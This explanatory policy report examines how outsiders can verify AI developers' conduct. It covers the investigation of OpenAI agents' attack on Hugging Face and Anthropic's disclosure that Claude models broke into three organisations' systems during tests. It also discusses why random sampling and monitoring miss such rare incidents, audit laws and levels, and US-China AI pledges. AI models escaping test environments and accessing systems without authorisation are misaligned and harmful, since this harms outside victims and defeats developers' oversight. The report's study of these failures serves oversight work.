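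The investigators also depended on OpenAI's tools, because they had far too much material to read themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

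The auditors in Gujarat became more honest once the plants no longer chose or paid them. METR and Redwood took no fee, but they needed OpenAI's permission to investigate and would need a developer's permission the next time. A law giving investigators a right of access could remove that pressure.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Nine days later, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and it encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to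 Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its records. Hugging Face's detection of its own break-in is therefore a poor guide to what other victims would notice.

Random checks would probably have missed these incidents too. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have had to examine about 55,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling works well when false records are fairly common, but finding something this rare requires searching nearly everything or having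 a good idea of where to look.

Many published accounts can also make a disclosure look better confirmed than it is. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. It dates the break-ins to between April and July, but it is an AI-generated summary of reported events, not an investigation. An outsider who reads Anthropic's post, five news stories and a database entry may still have evidence from only one source.

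### What governments heard and what they could test

Australia's government waited much longer for information than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. A hearing followed on 6 October.

Better monitoring might have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI did not know. But after it found out, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, although it told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack. A company may need time to establish what happened before it alarms a government. Still, monitoring cannot fix this kind of delay, because prompt reporting depends on the company's willingness or a legal duty.

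Governments can collect some evidence that does not depend on what a developer has noticed or wants to publish. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models in 122 runs of its own. Tests like these show how a model behaves in the government's test, but not what the developer's own agents have done. They are also too few to catch rare events by chance. At the rate Anthropic found in its records, 122 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one break-in, so a small set of tests has to create conditions that make the behaviour more likely.

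### Why good intentions were not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says it runs these tests to decide what safeguards its models need. A regulator could have correctly believed that both companies wanted to prevent such attacks and still not have known that the companies' own agents were carrying them out.

If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have said no, since it was asking Hugging Face about its own exposure that day. The answer would have been honest but wrong, even if the company's intentions were good. Trust that OpenAI shared the regulator's goals could not replace monitoring of what its agents did.

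In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts, but its staff misjudged how serious they were. An outside evaluator might have made the same mistake, so the case does not show that outside monitors would have prevented the attack. However, an evaluator with no stake in finishing the tests might have been quicker to recommend stopping them. More monitoring would not have been enough unless somebody understood the alerts and had the authority to act on them.

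Shared goals did affect how OpenAI responded after it discovered the attack. It stopped the tests, told the victim, and gave the investigators more data when they found gaps. Wijk and colleagues praise it for being forthcoming. A developer that did not care about the outcome could have ended the investigation after the first two days, when the investigators had too little evidence for firm conclusions.

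### Whether disclosure shows good faith

Some people see the disclosures as a reason to trust the companies more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A dishonest company could have kept quiet and hoped nobody would trace the attack.

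Anthropic's disclosure is probably the stronger evidence of honesty, because two of its three victims had noticed nothing. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had gone to the police and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so silence would have been risky. However, Anthropic came forward after OpenAI had already faced most of the embarrassment of going first. Both disclosures are evidence that the companies were honest about what they had found, but they do not show how good the companies are at finding such incidents.

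Voluntary disclosure is also easy to discourage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator fines a developer 30 for a break-in, however it comes to light, and that outsiders discover one in three hidden break-ins. Reporting costs the developer 30, while keeping quiet costs 10 on average. A developer that cares only about money will keep quiet unless the regulator cuts the fine for reported break-ins below 10 or raises the fine for concealed ones above 90. Better detection would raise the average cost of keeping quiet, so a regulator that can find break-ins itself has less need to reduce fines for companies that report them.

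### The incidents that nobody found

Any list of known incidents leaves out those that nobody noticed and those that a developer found but did not disclose. On 20 July, a list of publicly known cases would have included none of Anthropic's three, although they dated back to April. A company with no disclosed incidents may have better controls than its competitors, or it may not have searched its records. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

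The best-documented incidents happened in tests, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often customers' agents break into other systems. But they show a weakness in how developers supervise internal work, which agreements on pace would have to cover.

The incidents were also accidents, and an inquiry that works after an accident may fail when a developer is deliberately hiding something. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message-board records that METR and Redwood compared, and the investigators relied on its assurance that it had not edited the transcripts. A developer intent on concealment could have removed the same events from both sets. Hugging Face's records provided a partial outside check, but a secret training run might not have a victim whose records investigators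 could consult.

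## What audit laws and voluntary accords let outsiders check

METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. A law could give outsiders a right to that access. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws covering the developers of the most capable models. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

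Until then, outsiders in the United States depend mostly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit the outside evaluators Amodei called for, known as *embedded evaluators*.

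| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker may see | What becomes public | If the company fails | What rests on its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | The European Commission checks, or appoints experts | Documents on request, and the model itself | A summary of training content | Orders to fix or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Whatever the Commission does not know to ask about |
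| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | All "reasonably necessary" materials, perhaps only on site | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Whether its own safety rules are strict enough |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor | Officials receive risk assessments and incident reports | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Most claims about tests and safeguards |
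| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the contract allows | The state's criteria for auditors | No penalty for declining an audit | Almost everything, unless it chooses an audit |
| White House Accord | The developer; funding unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No legal penalty | Almost everything |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer; Anthropic pays its first evaluator | Employee-like access, with details unsettled | Findings, minus confidential material | No legal penalty | Whether access continues |

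### Laws built on a company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure. DLA Piper (2026) describes both as closely resembling the Illinois law except on audits. A developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish transparency reports and send state officials its risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents.

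Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins, both states ask developers only to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Disclosure still gives outsiders something to check. For example, a former employee could produce evidence that a company broke its published rule to test every model before release.

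The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a duty for large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's main safety requirements. The duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

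The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

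The main weakness of an audit under this law is that the developer writes many of the rules the auditor checks it against. The audit can confirm that a developer keeps its promises, even if it promised very little. The developer's framework has to cover subjects such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but the developer sets the thresholds. It may also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's old pause pledge had been part of such a framework, the company could have lawfully dropped it, and the next auditor would have checked the company against the weaker rule.

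The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins. If skipping a required test let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, the gain would exceed the fine. In the detection model described earlier, a developer that cared only about money and kept the gain would skip the test even if it knew auditors would catch it. The risk of bad publicity and lost customers also discourages violations, but the Act gives nobody a private right to sue over them.

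Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, but the Act defines these incidents narrowly. Most categories require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took weeks to disclose to Australia, met any of these conditions.

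### How an audit proceeds

A law that requires audits does not settle what a good audit would involve. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, was launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, alongside the launch.

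A hypothetical example shows the recommended steps. A developer claims that it tests every model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and adds safeguards before releasing any that scores above a set level. The developer and the auditor first sign a contract that fixes the audit's scope, and the auditor writes down in advance which results would count as a failure. The developer then provides several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, along with test logs, records of release decisions and staff to interview.

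The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, tries its own attacks, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also reads the release records to see whether managers waited for the results. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor controls the conclusions. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a shorter one. If the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards, the conclusion stops applying until someone has reviewed the change.

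An accurate finding about one model can still mislead, because a developer has many models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may find the main public product well controlled but miss a riskier version used internally or built for a particular customer. A finding can also go out of date when a developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The attack on Hugging Face supports this advice, since an audit of OpenAI's public products might never have looked at the internal tests that led to it.

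To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can catch | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks; use of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | The company's statements are largely true |
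| 2: moderate | Months; several systems, internal records, interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favourable tests | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Years; full access to all models and any part of the company | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and nobody has compromised the hardware |
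| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, with level 2 possible by mid-year and levels 3 and 4 possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

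The last column of the table matters most for the choice between verification and shared goals. An auditor at level 1 or 2 relies on a belief about the company's intentions, namely that it is not trying to deceive anyone. These audits mainly test competence, so they can show that a well-meaning developer is careless but cannot reassure a rival that suspects bad faith. According to Brundage and colleagues, a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high. They describe level 4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China might require it. Trust based strictly on verification therefore requires audits that nobody can yet perform.

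The Illinois Act does not set a level. It requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. An auditor who mostly read documents might satisfy the Act with something close to level 1, although the Act's right of access could support a higher level.

Independence and access also cannot make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the settings where researchers tested it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testing moves from single models to groups of agents. An honest auditor could thus confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and still not know how the model will behave.

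### When the company picks and pays the auditor

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But the Act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the result. Unlike Gujarat's old system, it does not require developers to change auditors after a few years.

An auditor whose fee is fixed in advance still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants next year's contract. Suppose, hypothetically, that an audit earns $1 million and a harsh report lowers the auditor's chance of winning the next contract from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the auditor an expected $400,000. Rules in other industries often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below such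 a limit, because there are few frontier developers. They suggest looking into payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

An auditor that charges nothing may still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may avoid findings that could keep them from examining future models. METR and Redwood admitted to a similar worry at OpenAI.

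California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, provides for certifying auditors but does not require audits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations may accept payment from the developers they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending any that misrepresent facts or have conflicts of interest, which gives auditors a reason not to be too lenient. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to publish the standards for assessing AI systems.

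No developer in California has to hire one of these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one incentive, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also provided for reports of misconduct by auditors.

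#### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company could notice things that a yearly visitor would miss. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators embedded at Anthropic will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly.

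Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such a partnership would disqualify an auditor under the Act. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, so they would not depend on Anthropic for income but would still depend on it for access.

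The companies and the evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

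Developers reasonably fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator with a single client depends more on that client and cannot compare developers. Another proposal would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators, which might make other staff less willing to speak frankly.

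Some staff may already be wary of talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's description of events, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. The company said that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

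The laws offer limited help to employees in this position. Illinois will protect staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside auditors among those recipients. New York's law contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

#### What a dependent auditor's word is worth

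An auditor that depends on a company for income or access can still provide useful evidence. Its criticisms are more convincing than its praise, because it had a reason to leave them out. Its factual findings are more reliable if another auditor could repeat the work and expose a false report, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, which should make their work easier to repeat. But if a developer stops auditors from keeping notes or copies, a second team may have little to compare with the first team's findings.

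Some audit conclusions, such as whether a company has a healthy safety culture, depend on judgement that nobody can repeat. Outsiders who accept them are trusting the auditor to resist pressure. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* asks policymakers for ways to establish "justified trust" in assessors as well as in AI systems.

#### What the White House Accord adds

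The White House Accord does little to reduce this dependence. CNBC reports that the signatories and the government had not decided who would fund the outside auditors, how much access the auditors would get or whom they would report to. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that the Biden administration also secured voluntary commitments on safety testing in 2023.

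Seven companies made those earlier commitments. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found more testing by people trying to break the models and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers, said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

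The same doubt applies to the Accord, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators before they signed it. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), had already described outside assessments as a useful supplement to internal ones "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues describe Meta and xAI as less consistent in working with outside assessors, so a published audit from either would be better evidence of the Accord's effect than one from Anthropic or OpenAI.

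### A regulator that can demand access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access that does not depend on an invitation or a contract. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and information, and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators may test the model through an interface or examine its source code.

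The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine in Illinois. In the detection model, a fine that large could deter a selfish developer even if the chance of being caught were modest.

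The Commission still has to know what to ask for. A developer that conceals a training run can leave it out of every document it hands over, as Iraq did with its secret sites. Routine checks also depend partly on evaluators whom developers find themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to independent external evaluations to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to be obeying the Act. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

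### What companies entrust to governments

Every check gives someone sensitive information. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The arrangement is voluntary, and Skadden describes its focus as cybersecurity and national security. During that month, officials could learn how well an unreleased model finds flaws in widely used software. The company would have to trust them to use that knowledge for defence and to keep the flaws and the model's abilities secret.

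Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step, according to Fortune. Their praise is weak evidence that they feel safe, because all three have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the administration.

Illinois has written some of its promises to developers into law. State officials must restrict reports on the internal use of models to people with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain incident reports or unredacted audit reports through freedom of information requests. But officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Act sets fines for developers that break its rules, but a developer whose secrets leaked from a state office would probably have to seek a remedy under other laws.

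Confidential computing could reduce the need for these promises. But Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about the British pilot than the Lawfare article is. They note that by January 2026 its developers had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use. A month of government testing on a leading model would therefore still involve a good deal of trust.

### How a company can know what a state does with its model

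Governments also buy AI, and a developer may want assurances about how they will use it. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the defence department's new name, disagreed over such an assurance. Anthropic said publicly that it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or in fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in using them for either, but insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

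If both statements were sincere, the two sides largely agreed about those uses and disagreed about who should have the final say. The department asked Anthropic to rely on the department's intentions and on the law, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would still hold if either changed. The department could reasonably worry about a supplier vetoing a lawful operation in the middle of a conflict, and Anthropic could reasonably worry that a supplier cannot easily find out how a government's lawyers interpret "lawful" in secret programmes.

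If Anthropic had got its way, a written limit would have given it grounds to object to any forbidden use it learned of, but no way to verify compliance. Holding out for such a promise can also be costly for a developer, as it was for Anthropic, which lost government business.

OpenAI said its own agreement with the department secured similar limits and practical ways to uphold them. It would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and have employees with security clearances involved in the work. A cloud model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor it or switch it off, which it could not do with a copy installed on a drone. Filters could block a request to choose targets, and cleared employees might notice a worrying pattern.

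These safeguards would show what users ask for more clearly than why they ask. An analyst who asks a model to summarise 10,000 messages might be studying a foreign army or watching American citizens, and the two requests could look almost the same. Employees with clearances may understand the context better, but secrecy rules would limit what they could tell their colleagues, let alone the public. Outsiders also cannot inspect a classified system to test OpenAI's description of its own safeguards.

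State audit laws will do little to help outsiders check how the federal government uses AI. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and Latham & Watkins report that California and New York make the same exception. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's safety framework without examining how a federal agency uses the developer's models.

A developer and a government could instead agree on an auditor with a security clearance, who would examine a random sample of the government's requests and report only whether they stayed within the contract. The government would control the auditor's clearance and access, so the developer would have the same reasons to doubt a favourable report as the public does when a developer chooses its own auditor.

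## What the United States and China have agreed on AI without verification

If an American developer cannot easily find out how its own government uses AI in secret programmes, a foreign government has even less chance. The United States and China have nevertheless exchanged promises, without inspections, about military AI, holding talks and warning each other about accidents.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

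American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the meeting a mismatch, in which Washington sent technical experts, Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Beijing also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa that relays Chinese radio. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

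The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader purpose, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

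The dialogue began in September during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington soon afterwards. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of the visit. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. (The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".)

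On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements.

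It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there is no known account of a meeting or its results. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House was referring to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published five days after that meeting, still described the next dialogue as due in November.

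### Where the two accounts differ

Both governments announced the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but only the American side is known to have described the military pledge. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the pledge. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He presented this as a goal rather than an agreement, and he did not mention military decisions. Beijing could therefore use an autonomous weapon later without contradicting anything it had published about the Shenzhen talks.

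Bessent described two different promises. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

The governments also disagree about where their talks should lead. Two days after the September summit, a Chinese spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but he is less opposed to rules made with Xi. After Shenzhen, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's Epoch Times report, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed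 To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Neither government has published such regulations.

### What would count as a breach

The table shows what the two governments would have to do to meet each commitment. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is an expectation rather than a commitment, but it raises the same questions.

| Commitment | What would break it | Could the other side tell? | Why accept it without checks |
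|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Letting software decide to launch | Probably not before a launch | Neither side is likely to want software starting a nuclear war |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Refusing to meet | Yes, immediately | Talking limits nothing |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Hiding a serious incident, once they define one | Only if the incident reached its systems or became public | Each side wants warnings and controls what it reports |
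| Exchange of testing methods (expected, November 2026) | Sharing misleading or outdated methods | Sometimes, by trying them | Each side chooses what to share |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026, by Bessent's account) | Unclear, since nobody has defined "involved" or "major" | Rarely | Each side can interpret it to suit its own forces |

The nuclear pledge is the clearest of these, but a state could keep it and still let AI shape the decision. Suppose a warning system reports a 90% chance that missiles are incoming and recommends a response, and a president has four minutes to confirm it. The president still makes the decision, but may have little basis for rejecting the recommendation. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI tools could give leaders false intelligence or favour escalation, even if no government hands over the launch decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University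 in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems, which would require much more detail than the 2024 pledge.

The military pledge has even less detail. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. If an officer approved a mission for 200 drones at nine o'clock and the drones selected their own targets until noon, the two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a human was involved. Satellite photographs of the drones would not show whether they wait for permission to fire. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Chinese officials could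 not tell from reading about it whether its procedures met Trump's promise.

The two militaries have another agreement, on how their ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and compliance with it is easier to observe. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers reviewed the year's compliance in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. When two aircraft meet, each crew can see and record how close the other comes, but could not see whether a person or a program had chosen the other aircraft's course.

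### Would each side keep the promises anyway?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the nuclear pledge needed no inspectors because each government had its own reasons for thinking human control was a good idea, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it.

This explanation requires that a state be better off keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches whatever its rival does. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that keeping humans in charge is worth 10 to the state if its rival does the same and 3 if its rival does not, while handing the decision to software is worth 4 and 0 in the same two cases. The state should then keep humans in charge whatever it believes about its rival, so it needs no trust of either kind.

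Decisions on a battlefield may be different, because a side that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. If the payoffs resemble those in the earlier example of two cautious firms, a state should wait only when it is at least 75% confident that its rival will too. It might sincerely prefer that both sides keep humans involved and still stop doing so for fear that its rival will. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He worries that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

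The explanation is hard to test. Nobody outside the two governments can observe whether they have kept the pledges, so the absence of known violations proves little. The reasoning is also circular if the only evidence that a state would have kept a promise anyway is that it made the promise. For the nuclear pledge, there is some independent evidence. In a 2021 position paper, three years before Xi and Biden made their statement, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

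The evidence on the wider military pledge is more mixed. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as American forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed them, but Kelly would have had less reason to propose them if he were certain that the military would keep humans in charge.

Neither government has publicly promised the other to limit training, delay a powerful model or reduce its supply of chips. These omissions fit the same explanation, because these are the areas where a state that kept its word could lose most if its rival cheated, though the governments may also have avoided such limits because they did not want them.

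Even a correct belief about a rival's preferences can become outdated. Soviet leaders did not share the American view that biological weapons had little military use, and a future government in Washington or Beijing may not share the current one's view of AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance lasts only until one of them leaves office.

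### What a warning channel could do

A War on the Rocks article argues that observers should judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures, because the agreements do not restrain AI development or change the balance of power. An earlier measure of this kind was the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations.

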